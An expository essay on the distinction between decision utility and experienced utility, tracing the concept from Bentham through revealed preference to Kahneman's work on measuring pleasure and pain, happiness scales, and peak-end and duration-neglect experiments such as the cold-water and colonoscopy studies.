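# Decision Utility and Experienced Utility: What People Choose, What They Enjoy, and Which Should Count as Welfare

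## What are decision utility and experienced utility?

Decision utility and experienced utility are two measures of how good an outcome is for a person. Decision utility is the weight the outcome carries in that person's choices, and an observer infers it from those choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels to the person living through it. For most of the past century, economists have used "utility" to mean decision utility, although experienced utility is the older meaning. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, illustrated the difference with an example suggested by the economist Paul Romer.

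A man with profound amnesia has two toasters in his kitchen. The one on the right works normally, but the one on the left gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, and he gasps and pulls back his hand. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and doesn't expect another, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility. Someone who recorded which toaster he chose every morning for years could not tell from those choices that one of them hurts him, but could tell by seeing him gasp.

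### From pleasure to choice

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham needed only one term, utility, by which he meant a thing's tendency to produce pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain. A thing is in someone's interest, on his account, when it tends to add to the sum of that person's pleasures or reduce the sum of their pains. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he put mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", which show people what they ought to do and also determine what they will do. If pleasure and pain do both, a person's choices cannot differ much from what is good for that person. But the amnesiac's shock gives him a reason to use the other toaster without affecting which toaster he uses.

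In a note to the 1823 edition, Bentham complained that the word "utility" did not bring pleasure and pain to mind as clearly as "happiness" did. Economists mostly kept his meaning through the nineteenth century. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth imagined an instrument that would continuously record the intensity of a person's pleasure. Plotted over time, the readings would form a curve, and the area under it would be the quantity of happiness in that period. Economists later dropped pleasure and pain from the meaning of "utility".

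Bruni and Sugden (2007), in *The road not taken*, date the break between economics and psychology to the start of the twentieth century. They write that neoclassical economics rested on theoretical and experimental psychology until the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto recast it as a separate science of rational choice. Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, follows consumer choice theory from the cardinal utility of the 1870s through an ordinal revolution in the 1930s to revealed preference. Cardinal utility numbers represent amounts, so the size of the gap between two of them is meaningful, while ordinal numbers only rank the options. If a woman prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the ordinal utilities 3, 2 and 1 describe her preferences exactly as well as 300, 2 and 1.

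The British economist Lionel Robbins gave one of the best-known reasons for treating utility as only a ranking of preferences. Robbins (1932) accepted that each person ranks goods in order of preference, but denied that anyone could compare the satisfactions of two people. He was objecting to a popular argument for redistribution, which holds that people value an extra pound less as their income rises, so a pound means less to the rich than to the poor, and moving money from rich to poor therefore raises total satisfaction, provided that production does not suffer. If two observers disagree about whether a man, A, prefers one good to another at given prices, they can ask him, or put him in the situation and watch. But they have no such test if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. Robbins wrote that examining the two men's bloodstreams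 "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". Asking them would not settle the question either, since each may claim to be the more satisfied.

Robbins's argument in this passage concerns comparisons between people, though economists often cite it as if he had shown that experience cannot be measured. It does not apply to the toaster example, which requires only a comparison between two mornings in one man's life. Robbins was also willing to learn about people's preferences by asking them.

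John Hicks, another British economist, reworked the theory so that it needed only the rankings. Robbins reports in a footnote to the 1935 edition of his book that Hicks proposed replacing the name "law of diminishing marginal utility" with a law of increasing rate of substitution. The new name refers to a trade rather than to a shrinking quantity of satisfaction. The more bread a person already has, the more additional bread it takes to make up for losing an ounce of cheese. An economist can observe this trade without any view about how it feels to eat bread.

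In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson objected that even the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he proposed to build the theory of demand from purchases alone. Suppose a shopper buys a bundle of goods x at prices p, when another bundle y would have cost no more (p·y ≤ p·x). Her purchase reveals that she prefers x to y. Samuelson required her choices to be consistent, so if she buys y at some other prices q, x must cost more than y at those prices (q·x > q·y). Economists now call this requirement the weak axiom of revealed preference, and they call the general method of inferring preferences from choices revealed preference. The axiom doesn't refer to pleasure, so a shopper who consistently bought things she did not enjoy would still satisfy it.

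Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds that Samuelson explored contrasting approaches in 1936 and 1937 and advocated ordinal utility from about mid-1938. Moscati therefore considers the usual picture of Samuelson, as a behaviourist who wanted to free economics from utility, misleading. So the word "utility" survived as a summary of what a person would choose.

### Two arguments for ignoring experience

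Kahneman and colleagues find two standard arguments behind this change. One is that nobody can observe or measure subjective experience. The other is that nobody needs to, because rational people who want the best experience will choose whatever gives it to them, so their experience can be inferred from their choices.

An economist who accepts the first argument cannot check the second, because that would require a measure of experience to compare with choices. Kahneman and colleagues make a related complaint. Once "utility" meant only what choices reveal, economists used the claim that people maximize utility to interpret other facts, but did not test it. With a separate measure of experience, the claim can be tested. Kahneman and colleagues expected it to be a good approximation in many situations and badly wrong in others.

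They answer the first argument by pointing out that the loudness of a noise and the warmth of a hand are just as private as pain, and that psychologists have long measured both. How far pleasure and pain can be measured in the same way is a technical question with its own difficulties. The second argument is more interesting because it could be true. We can see more easily what would make it true if we use more precise terms than "experience" and "choice".

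### One holiday, five utilities

Most outcomes that people care about last longer than a moment, and a person can evaluate them before, during and afterwards. Kahneman and colleagues therefore distinguish five kinds of utility. One of their own examples of an extended outcome is a safari in Kenya, and a single traveller on such a trip can supply all five. (The figures here are invented.)

Before she books, the traveller imagines the week on safari and expects to love nearly all of it. That expectation is the trip's predicted utility. She then chooses the safari over a week at the seaside, and she would have paid up to 4,000 dollars for it. The choice and the sum reveal its decision utility. The two utilities can differ, though they are easy to confuse because people often choose what they expect to enjoy. She might have expected to enjoy the seaside more but booked the safari because her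 daughter longed to see elephants.

On the trip, a beeper prompts her several times a day to rate how she feels at that moment, from −10 to +10, where zero means neither pleasant nor unpleasant. She enters +9 beside a family of lions, −4 in a hot jeep on a bad road and +1 on most evenings. Each rating measures instant utility, the pleasure or distress of a single moment. Physiological signs could supplement or replace the ratings.

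Total utility is the value of the whole week, which an analyst calculates from those momentary ratings using stated rules. The traveller feels, reports or acts on the other four kinds of utility, but not this one. Kahneman and colleagues call it a normative concept because the choice of rules is a claim about how moments ought to count.

Months later a friend asks how the trip was. She thinks of the lions and says that it was wonderful. This overall verdict is remembered utility. It can be wrong about how the week felt, whereas the rating she gave in the jeep could hardly be wrong about how she felt at that moment. Showing the photographs and telling the story may also be a pleasure in itself, which is new instant utility. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this by treating the safari and the later slide shows and storytelling as one outcome. An analyst who counted only the trip itself would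 get a different total.

### How economists get from choice to welfare

Standard welfare economics, which studies whether people are better or worse off, relies almost entirely on decision utility. It usually measures welfare by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain something. If the traveller would have paid up to 4,000 dollars for the safari, which cost her 3,000, economists put her gain at 1,000 dollars. A government deciding whether to protect a wildlife reserve can estimate such sums for everyone affected, add them up and compare the total with the cost. But adding them brings back Robbins's problem, because it assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a rich visitor as to a poor one, which no observation of their choices could show.

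The method follows a rule that economists call consumer sovereignty, which says that consumers are the judges of what is good for them. An analyst who thinks safaris are overrated still records 4,000 dollars. The rule is attractive because it keeps the analyst's tastes out of the calculation and uses information about people's circumstances that they have and officials lack.

Measuring welfare by willingness to pay also gives a strange answer in the amnesiac's case. He would pay nothing to swap the faulty toaster for a sound one, since as far as he knows they are the same, so by this measure repairing it is worth nothing to him. A defender of the standard method can reply that he would pay if he knew about the shocks. That is surely right, but the defender is now relying on a choice the man has not made, and has had to find out about the shocks from something other than his choices.

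Robbins himself would not have treated the step from choice to welfare as science. He insisted that economics is neutral between ends, and that a market is not desirable just because it satisfies demand as fully as possible. The step therefore needs a further premise. One possible premise is that a good life consists in getting what one prefers, in which case feelings matter only so far as people have preferences about them. Another is that choices are good evidence of something else that matters, such as how people's lives feel to them. The second argument for ignoring experience relies on this latter premise, so its strength depends on how good that evidence is.

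### When choice tracks experience

For choices to be reliable evidence of experience, roughly three things have to be true.

People must remember their experiences accurately enough to rank them correctly, because past feelings can guide later choices only through memory. Kahneman and colleagues observe that people can learn from personal experience to maximize only the utility they remember. An amnesiac could eat a thousand breakfasts without learning which he enjoys. If memory distorts an episode, practice will not correct the error, because the person learns from the distorted version.

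People must also predict accurately how much they will enjoy what they choose. Someone who remembers past holidays well may still misjudge how much they would enjoy a first safari, and even a familiar pleasure can change with repetition or age. Prediction matters most for choices people make once or twice in a lifetime, because they have the fewest relevant memories.

Finally, people must be aiming for good experiences when they choose. Kahneman and colleagues hint at this condition in the second argument, which covers only rational agents "who wish to do so". People make many choices for other reasons. A man who sits up all night with a dying friend is not trying to have a pleasant night, so his choice is little evidence of how the night felt.

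A person whose memory and prediction are both wrong might still choose well by luck, because errors can cancel out, but nobody could count on this. It also matters a great deal which condition fails. A person who misremembers or mispredicts has made a mistake, and would probably agree on learning the facts. But someone who aims at something other than pleasure may have made no mistake at all, and an adviser who "corrected" the man at the bedside would have misunderstood him. Finding that someone's choices and feelings diverge is not enough to tell which of these has happened.

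### A separate value judgment

For this reason Kahneman and colleagues claimed less for experience than their title suggests. They did not endorse Bentham's view of pleasure and pain as sovereign masters. They wrote that their analysis applies only to outcomes for which "a separate value judgment" makes experienced utility a relevant standard. These outcomes are only part of human life, but the set is "certainly not empty". Kahneman later changed his view of how much experience should count. The three also did not intend to argue for paternalism. They thought the usual argument for leaving people alone, that people generally know what is good for them, was weaker than economists supposed, and that the value of freedom and the danger of abused power provided a better argument.

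They did not say how to make the separate judgment. *Back to Kahneman* (Read, 2024) proposes two tests. First, the measurement must capture everything relevant in how the person feels at each moment, not just the pain or pleasure the researcher asked about. Second, the episode must be independent of the rest of the person's life, so that its value stays the same whatever comes before and after. Read doubts that many episodes pass. A safari that turns a bored accountant into a zoologist plainly fails the second test, and even an unpleasant medical examination may leave a fear of doctors. The amnesiac's breakfast does unusually well on the second test because he forgets the shock and carries nothing of it into the rest of his day. This makes it a clear example, but also a reason to be cautious about generalizing from him to other people.

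## Can the pleasure or pain of an experience be measured and added up?

To check whether people's choices give them good experiences, a researcher has to put a number on how good or bad each moment feels and then combine those numbers into one for the whole episode.

### Measuring a moment

Kahneman and colleagues rest their case for measuring pleasure and pain on psychophysics, the study of how sensations vary with the stimuli that cause them. Reported intensity often follows a power function, ψ = k·Iᵃ, where I is the strength of the stimulus, ψ is the reported sensation, k is a constant and a is an exponent that differs between senses. The curves have much the same shape for different people, including those for the pleasure of drinking sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. People who picked numbers at random would not produce such similar curves. But this similarity doesn't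 prove that two people who both report a 7 feel equally bad, because one of them might feel everything twice as strongly and still produce a curve of the same shape.

A scale that runs from pain to pleasure also needs a zero. If someone puts one hand in each of two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold, even though the temperatures differ. Kahneman and colleagues think that "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" is an equally recognizable state, and that it gives a fixed point for comparing one person's experiences at different moments and perhaps even the experiences of different people. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, doubts that the zero stays fixed. A man who becomes rich enough to eat caviar may stop enjoying tuna. Kahneman and colleagues can reply that the tuna now has a different effect on him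 and that neutral feels as it always did. But his ratings of tuna would also fall if he enjoyed it as much as ever and had merely become stricter about what he calls pleasant.

Of the several ways researchers collect ratings, continuous or very frequent rating gives the most detailed record. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, viewers of short films moved a sliding knob to show how they felt from moment to moment. In another study, patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Rating an experience could change it, although several studies found little or no effect on how people judged the episode afterwards. The physicians' own ratings of each patient's overall discomfort correlated at 0.67 with the patients' ratings, so an onlooker can see a good deal of what a patient feels, although a physician who underrated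 everyone's pain by the same amount would get the same correlation. The method suits short episodes in which people have little else to do, and a knob that records only pain will miss the fear or relief that comes with it.

To study ordinary life, researchers prompt people with beepers like the safari traveller's, a method called experience sampling. This avoids errors of memory, but it records nothing between prompts, and people are probably least likely to answer in the middle of a quarrel or an emergency.

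Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004), in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience*, proposed the Day Reconstruction Method, which covers a whole day without interrupting it. Respondents write a diary of the previous day as a series of episodes, then rate how they felt during each one. The version listed by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health has twelve feelings, four positive and eight negative, each rated from 0 ("not at all") to 6. The diaries of 909 employed women closely matched what earlier studies had found by experience sampling. This match is good evidence that the method reproduces known patterns across groups, but weaker evidence that any one woman correctly remembered how she felt during a particular episode.

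An analyst still has to combine the twelve ratings for each episode into one number. One way is to subtract the average negative feeling from the average positive one, but this assumes that respondents use the numbers the same way for every feeling and that a point of worry cancels a point of enjoyment. Kahneman and Krueger (2006), in *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being*, proposed a measure that assumes less, the U-index, which is the share of a person's time in which the strongest feeling is a negative one. If a woman is awake for 16 hours, and frustration or worry is stronger than every positive feeling during two of them, her U-index for the day is 2/16, or 12.5 percent. Only the order of her ratings within each episode matters, so a tendency to give high or low numbers makes no difference, provided that she treats all feelings alike. The drawback is that an hour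 of mild irritation counts as much as an hour of agony.

### From moments to a total

The U-index adds up time but not intensity. Kahneman and colleagues worked out what one must assume to get a total that includes both. Let f be a utility profile, which gives the instant utility f(t) at each time t, measured from the start of an episode. Write f & g for the profile f followed by the profile g. Write f ≽ g if f has at least as much total utility as g, and f ~ g if they have the same. The four axioms are as follows.

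- Axiom 1, neutral concatenation: adding a stretch of time at instant utility 0 does not change the total, so f & 0 ~ f.
- Axiom 2, monotonicity in instant utility: raising instant utility never lowers the total. If f and g are equally long and f(t) ≥ g(t) at every t, then f ≽ g.
- Axiom 3, monotonicity in total utility: replacing part of an experience with something better makes the whole better. If f ≽ g, then f & h ≽ g & h and h & f ≽ h & g, and a strict preference stays strict.
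- Axiom 4, cardinality of instant utility: suppose that f′ is f with instant utility raised by a constant c for s minutes, and g′ is g with the same increase for the same length of time. Then f′ ≽ g′ exactly when f ≽ g.

Under some technical conditions such as continuity, they prove two theorems. By Theorem 1, Axioms 1, 2 and 3 hold if and only if there is a nondecreasing function v, with v(0) = 0, such that

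f ≽ g exactly when ∫ v(f(t)) dt ≥ ∫ v(g(t)) dt.

By Theorem 2, Axioms 1, 2 and 4 hold if and only if the function v is unnecessary:

f ≽ g exactly when ∫ f(t) dt ≥ ∫ g(t) dt.

The second integral is the area under the curve that Edgeworth imagined in 1881.

Axiom 1 lets an analyst compare episodes of different lengths. To compare an 8-minute procedure with a 24-minute one, the analyst adds 16 neutral minutes to the shorter one and compares the two minute by minute. Together with Axiom 2, it also implies that adding pain to an episode cannot improve it. Suppose a painful stretch p follows an episode f. Because p is below zero throughout, f & p can be no better than f & 0, which is exactly as good as f. People often break this rule when they judge an episode from memory.

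Axiom 3 is the reason for adding moments rather than combining them in some other way. It implies separability, which means that the contribution of one stretch of time does not depend on the stretches around it. Suppose the longest possible episode is divided into n equal intervals, with n at least 3, and instant utility is constant within each, with values x₁ to xₙ. By a theorem of the economist W. M. Gorman, an analyst can rank the profiles by a sum V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ), with a separate function for each interval. By Axiom 1, an interval at level x surrounded by neutral time is worth the same wherever it falls, so the functions must all be identical. As the intervals get shorter, the sum becomes an integral. Only the amount of time at each level of instant utility therefore counts, not the order of the moments.

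The first three axioms require only that the ratings have a fixed zero and rank moments correctly. The function v converts the ranks into amounts, but Theorem 1 does not determine the shape of v. Axiom 4 does so by making a rise in a minute's rating from 2 to 3 worth as much as a rise from 7 to 8. In symbols, v(x + ε) − v(x) = v(ε) for every x and ε, and a nondecreasing function with this property is a straight line. (Theorem 2 can omit Axiom 3 because Axioms 1 and 4 already imply as much of it as the proof needs.) Both theorems only rank episodes. To call the area itself the amount of total utility, an analyst must also assume that the total for two episodes in a row is the sum of their separate totals.

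Suppose an episode consists of 10 minutes at +6 and 60 minutes at −2. Under all these assumptions, its total utility is 10 × 6 + 60 × (−2) = −60, so it was bad overall. Under only the first three axioms, it was good overall if v(6) is more than six times |v(−2)|, because the pain lasted six times as long as the pleasure. By the raw ratings, the pleasure was only three times as intense as the pain.

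This reasoning is useful even to someone who distrusts the ratings, because a clock can measure the durations. Anyone who says the ten minutes of pleasure outweighed the hour of pain has to accept that the pleasure was more than six times as intense as the pain, which may be hard to believe. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that addicts who do not regret their addiction give too little weight to how long each part of it lasts.

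Trade-offs between intensity and time could also reveal the shape of v. Mitrouchev gives the example of an observer who judges one minute at −5 to be as bad as two minutes at −3, which implies that v(−5) = 2·v(−3). Enough judgments like this would determine the whole function. But the observer would be making judgments about someone else's ratings, and two observers might well disagree.

### Does it matter what comes before and after?

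Separability seems obviously false at first. Most people would rather have a beer after a football match than before it. In Mitrouchev's example, John plays football and then has a beer, and he rates the football 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. When he has the beer first, he rates it 5 and the football −3, because he is running on a full stomach, for a total of 2.

Kahneman and colleagues anticipated this kind of case. They agree that separability is unreasonable for events, giving the similar example that the appeal of an afternoon walk depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. They claim separability only for instant utilities, which must already include any effects of what has happened and what the person expects to happen. John's ratings change because they include these effects. A counterexample would need the same ratings in a different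 order, such as a 7 followed by a 6, and a reason to think that the total had changed. Mitrouchev also reports Kahneman's thought experiment about a man who wins 500 dollars, then 10,000 dollars, and suddenly dies. The man would enjoy the prizes more in that order than in reverse. But if all we know is that he had two pleasures before he died, one greater than the other, Kahneman sees no compelling reason to care which came first.

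Mitrouchev is not satisfied, and suggests that separability should apply only to episodes far enough apart in time not to affect each other. The theory may not need this restriction, because John's case is consistent with the axiom. But anyone using the theory has to take the ratings from the sequence as the person lived it. A researcher cannot measure the pleasure of a beer on Monday and of a football match on Thursday, and add the two to find out how good it would be to have both on Saturday.

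This is also the best way to understand Read's doubt that researchers can value an episode apart from the life around it. An examination may leave a patient afraid of doctors, which will lower her instant utility on later days. The theory counts that loss on those days, so the total for her life includes it. But a researcher who stops recording when she leaves the hospital misses these later effects, and recording for another week or year would capture only some of them. So the axioms work best for totaling a whole life, which nobody has recorded, and studies of single episodes have to assume that the rest of the life would have gone about equally well either way.

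Someone might still prefer a life that goes from misery to joy over one that goes from joy to misery, even if both contain the same moments. The ratings would already include any pleasure from the improvement. A person who still has this preference after accounting for that pleasure cares about the shape of a life as well as how it feels, and the theory does not cover that concern.

Time neutrality is the related assumption that a minute at a given level of pleasure or pain counts the same whenever it happens. Economists usually allow people to discount the future, or give later outcomes less weight. Kahneman and colleagues reply that people make a decision at a particular time, when some outcomes are near and others far away, whereas total utility is not assessed from any particular time. They add that discounting favours actions that bring immediate benefits and long-term harm, as many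 self-destructive habits do.

Mitrouchev objects that people may have their own reasons for weighting times differently. A man might rate getting up for work at −2 and playing with his cat in the evening at +7, and care more about the evening than the ratings imply. But if he cares more because he enjoys the evening more, the +7 already reflects that, and an extra weight would count it twice. Mitrouchev himself cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined someone indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, who would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over much milder pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain. Mitrouchev leaves open whether people always need a reason to weight times differently. For measuring how an episode felt, time neutrality seems right, since a pain does not hurt less because it happened on a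 Tuesday. A more practical worry is that the rating scale may change over the years, as Kahneman and colleagues concede it probably does between infancy and adulthood.

### Do equal steps on the scale mean equal steps in feeling?

Theorem 2 requires equal steps in the ratings to represent equal steps in feeling. Economists have mostly debated this requirement for survey questions about happiness or life satisfaction, where researchers average the answers across people instead of adding them across minutes. The problem is the same, because averaging also requires amounts and not just ranks.

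Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argued that happiness surveys can hardly ever establish which of two groups is happier on average. A common American question offers the answers "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". If everyone in one town answers "pretty happy", while another town splits evenly between "very happy" and "not too happy", both towns average 2 when the answers are scored 3, 2 and 1. But the divided town averages 2.5 if "very happy" should be scored 4, and 1.5 if "not too happy" should be scored 0. People who give the same answer may also differ in how happy they are. Without any assumption about those differences, group A is certain to be at least as happy as group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving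 the middle one. Bond and Lang found that none of the comparisons they examined met this condition.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve within each group, but a distribution that is bell-shaped on one reading of the scale can be lopsided on another. Suppose happiness on the original reading is h, with mean μ and variance σ², and the true amount is exp(c·h) for some positive c, which stretches the happy end of the scale. The group's average is then exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), so a larger variance raises it. If group A has mean 1 and variance 1, and group B has mean 0.8 and variance 1.4, A is ahead on the original reading, they tie at c = 1, and B is ahead for any larger c. A mirror-image transformation stretches the unhappy end, so a larger variance lowers the average. A ranking holds under every transformation of both kinds only if the groups' variances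 are exactly equal.

Bond and Lang's (2018) empirical appendix covers nine well-known findings, including the Easterlin paradox, that average happiness in a country does not always rise with its income. If happiness is assumed to follow a bell curve, American surveys from 1973 to 2006 show that it was slightly lower on average, and varied less, when national income was higher. Stretching the unhappy end of the scale therefore reverses the result. Average happiness rises with income once c passes about 0.68 in that direction, though the rise becomes statistically significant at the 5 percent level only at 2.25. Whether Americans became happier as they became richer thus depends partly on how much worse misery is than mild discontent. Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups use the answers in the same way, and rejected this in every case they could test. With only three possible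 answers, researchers cannot tell whether men are happier than women or have lower standards for calling themselves happy.

Some comparisons do not require an evenly spaced scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) point out in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* that stretching the scale does not change which of two groups has the higher median. Stretching also does not change the U-index if the stretch is the same for every feeling. But neither measure gives a total that reflects intensity. Such a total requires a scale that is at least roughly even, and *A Happy Probability* (2024) sensibly suggests asking how close the scale comes to being even rather than whether it is exactly even.

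In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 observations from Britain, Germany and Australia to test whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health predicted whether they would move, separate, quit or go into hospital in the following year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted this better than a set of economic and social variables, though often by a small margin. The chance of leaving also fell fairly steadily with each additional point of satisfaction. If the step from 3 to 4 were much larger than the step from 7 to 8, one would expect a sharper drop between 3 and 4.

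That inference assumes that the chance of leaving is roughly proportional to how people feel. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025) object more broadly in *Discourse on measurement* that a number can predict behaviour or health without measuring anything. The number of Beach Boys records someone has bought would predict arthritis, because the buyers are mostly older, but nobody would treat it as a measure of health. The objection seems too strong in this case, since a question about job satisfaction is at least about what it is supposed to measure. Still, prediction cannot establish how far apart the points on the scale are. Also, a researcher who trusted ratings of feelings only when they predicted choices could not use them to discover that people were choosing badly.

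Kaiser and Lepinteur (revised June 2026) asked people directly how they read the scale. Respondents in Britain and the United States rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then placed the eleven answers along a line to show how far apart they had taken them to be. Kaiser and Lepinteur measured how uneven each person's spacing was by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by its largest possible value, so 0 means all the gaps are equal and 1 means a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average was about 0.17, and around 36 percent of respondents said they wanted perfectly equal gaps. People may space the answers evenly because the numbers are evenly spaced, without thinking about their feelings. But when Kaiser and Lepinteur had people rate their own height from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with their actual heights, the figure was similar, about 0.14.

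They then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers on well-being. About 60 percent of them could change direction under some reading of the scale, which supports Bond and Lang. The figure fell to about 25 percent when departures from even spacing were no larger than the average they had measured. Within that limit, almost none of the statistically significant results behind the papers' conclusions could change direction. The sizes of effects were much more sensitive to the spacing. Based on a survey of 1.2 million Americans, it would take about $226,000 a year to make up for the loss of well-being from unemployment if the scale was evenly spaced. With a plausible amount of unevenness, the estimate ranged from $186,000 to $312,000.

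Total utility depends on these relative sizes because it weighs the intensity of pleasures against the intensity of pains. They matter more when the balance is close. In the episode with 10 minutes at +6 and 60 minutes at −2, the total would be positive only if the pleasure were worth more than twice its rating, or the pain less than half. If the unpleasant part had lasted only 25 minutes, the total would be +10, but it would turn negative if a rating of −2 really stood for −2.5.

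## Do people choose by what they felt or by what they remember?

Some tests of people's choices do not need an evenly spaced scale. If one episode contains all the pain of another, followed by more, it is worse however the scale is spaced, provided that zero is neutral. Someone who has lived through both and asks to repeat the longer one is therefore choosing the worse experience. In the early 1990s Kahneman and several collaborators got most people to make this choice. They proposed that people judge a past episode by a few of its moments and then choose by that judgment.

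### Films and colonoscopies

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 students short films without plots. The pleasant ones included penguins diving off a glacier and a puppy playing with a flower, and the unpleasant ones included an amputation. Twelve of the films came in two versions, one about three times as long. Each student saw the short version of half of these and the long version of the rest. The students rated their feelings throughout with a sliding knob, and after each film they marked on a line how much pleasure or displeasure it had given them overall.

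Students' ratings of a film's most intense moment and of its last ten seconds predicted these overall ratings well. For each student, Fredrickson and Kahneman added the two ratings and correlated the sum with the student's overall ratings. The average correlation was 0.78 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. After they controlled for this sum, the correlation between a film's length and its overall rating was only 0.06 for pleasant films and −0.02 for unpleasant ones. Long unpleasant films got worse overall ratings than short ones, about 65 against 55 on a 100-point line, but viewers' discomfort grew as the films went on, and this growth accounted for the difference.

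Psychologists call the first pattern the peak-end rule. If P is the instant utility of the most intense moment and E is the instant utility at the end, then

remembered utility ≈ (P + E) / 2.

The second pattern is duration neglect, in which an episode's length has little effect of its own on how people remember it. Fredrickson and Kahneman compared memory to a set of photographs, which do not show how long a scene lasted. The students noticed the difference in length, estimating that the long films lasted about twice as long as the short ones, but gave it little weight. For the unpleasant films, the peak alone predicted the ratings slightly better than the peak and end together, so in this experiment the evidence for the "end" half of the rule came from the pleasant films.

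The results were similar for the colonoscopy patients who reported their pain every 60 seconds during procedures lasting between 4 and 69 minutes. Kahneman and colleagues report in *Back to Bentham?* that the average of a patient's worst and final pain correlated at 0.67 with the patient's later rating of the total pain, while the length of the procedure correlated at only 0.03. The physicians' judgments of whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were also almost unrelated to how long the procedure had taken.

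### Choosing the longer pain

These people may have misunderstood the question. Someone who hears "how much discomfort did you experience overall?" may think it means how bad the discomfort got. A choice between two episodes is harder to misunderstand.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold one hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, each student held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Some students did the long trial first and others did it second. They knew from the start to expect three trials, and after the first two they chose which one to repeat as the third. Twenty-two of the 32 (69 percent) chose the long one, although the short one would have caused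 them less pain overall.

During both trials the students recorded their pain on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them it fell by at least two points in the extra half-minute, from an average of 8.5 at 60 seconds to 4.4 at 90 seconds. If 8.5 was the peak of both trials, the peak-end scores were:

- short trial: (8.5 + 8.5) / 2 = 8.5
- long trial: (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45

By this measure the long trial was clearly less bad. But if the pain fell steadily, the extra half-minute added 30 × 6.45, or about 194 point-seconds of pain. The first minute contained at most 60 × 8.5 = 510 point-seconds, so the long trial involved at least 38 percent more total pain.

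Seventeen of these 21 students chose to repeat the long trial. The other eleven felt little or no relief as the water warmed, so their peak-end scores for the two trials were about the same, and only five of them chose the long trial. The peak-end rule predicts both results. Recording the pain did not cause the effect, since 24 of 37 new participants (65 percent) chose the long trial when the experiment was repeated without the recording.

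The students do not seem to have wanted anything that the long trial offered. None of them described its last half-minute as pleasant, and they felt more relief after the short trial. But most of them wrongly believed that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. Their choices correlated at 0.80 with their comparisons of overall discomfort, and at only 0.16 with those of length. One student, after comparing the two durations, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

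Kahneman and colleagues attribute the neglect of duration to inattention rather than forgetting, because most students knew which trial had been longer. That majority was narrow, at 17 of 32. Nine students reported no difference, and six thought the long trial was the shorter one.

Better evidence for their explanation comes from showing people two episodes side by side. In an earlier experiment, Varey and Kahneman showed people the discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. People who judged one series at a time considered 2-5-8-4 less unpleasant than 2-5-8, even though it adds five minutes of discomfort. But Kahneman and colleagues report in *Back to Bentham?* that people who had to choose between a long and a short series of this kind almost always chose the short one. So people do care about duration when the comparison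 draws attention to it. The cold-water students could compare only their memories of the two trials, and they chose the trial whose memory they disliked less.

Schreiber and Kahneman found the same preference with unpleasant sounds. One sound lasted ten seconds at 78 decibels, and another was the same but with four more seconds at 66 decibels. Listeners more often chose to hear the longer one again. They heard the two sounds back to back, so they had very little time to forget either. The preference persisted over ten decisions, so practice did not correct it.

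### A trial with hospital patients

If a gentler ending improves the memory of a painful procedure, doctors might use it to make patients more willing to come back. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested this with 682 patients. For a randomly chosen half, the physician left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable, but usually less painful than what came before. The patients had agreed to take part in a study but did not know which version they got.

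| | Standard procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the final three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The patients who had the extended procedure remembered it as about 10 percent less unpleasant, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water study that people remember an experience with more total pain as less unpleasant. The procedures varied so much in length that the groups' average durations differed by less than a minute. Multiplying average pain by average length gives roughly 99 point-minutes for the standard group and 97 for the extended group, so the measurements do not show that the extended group suffered more in total.

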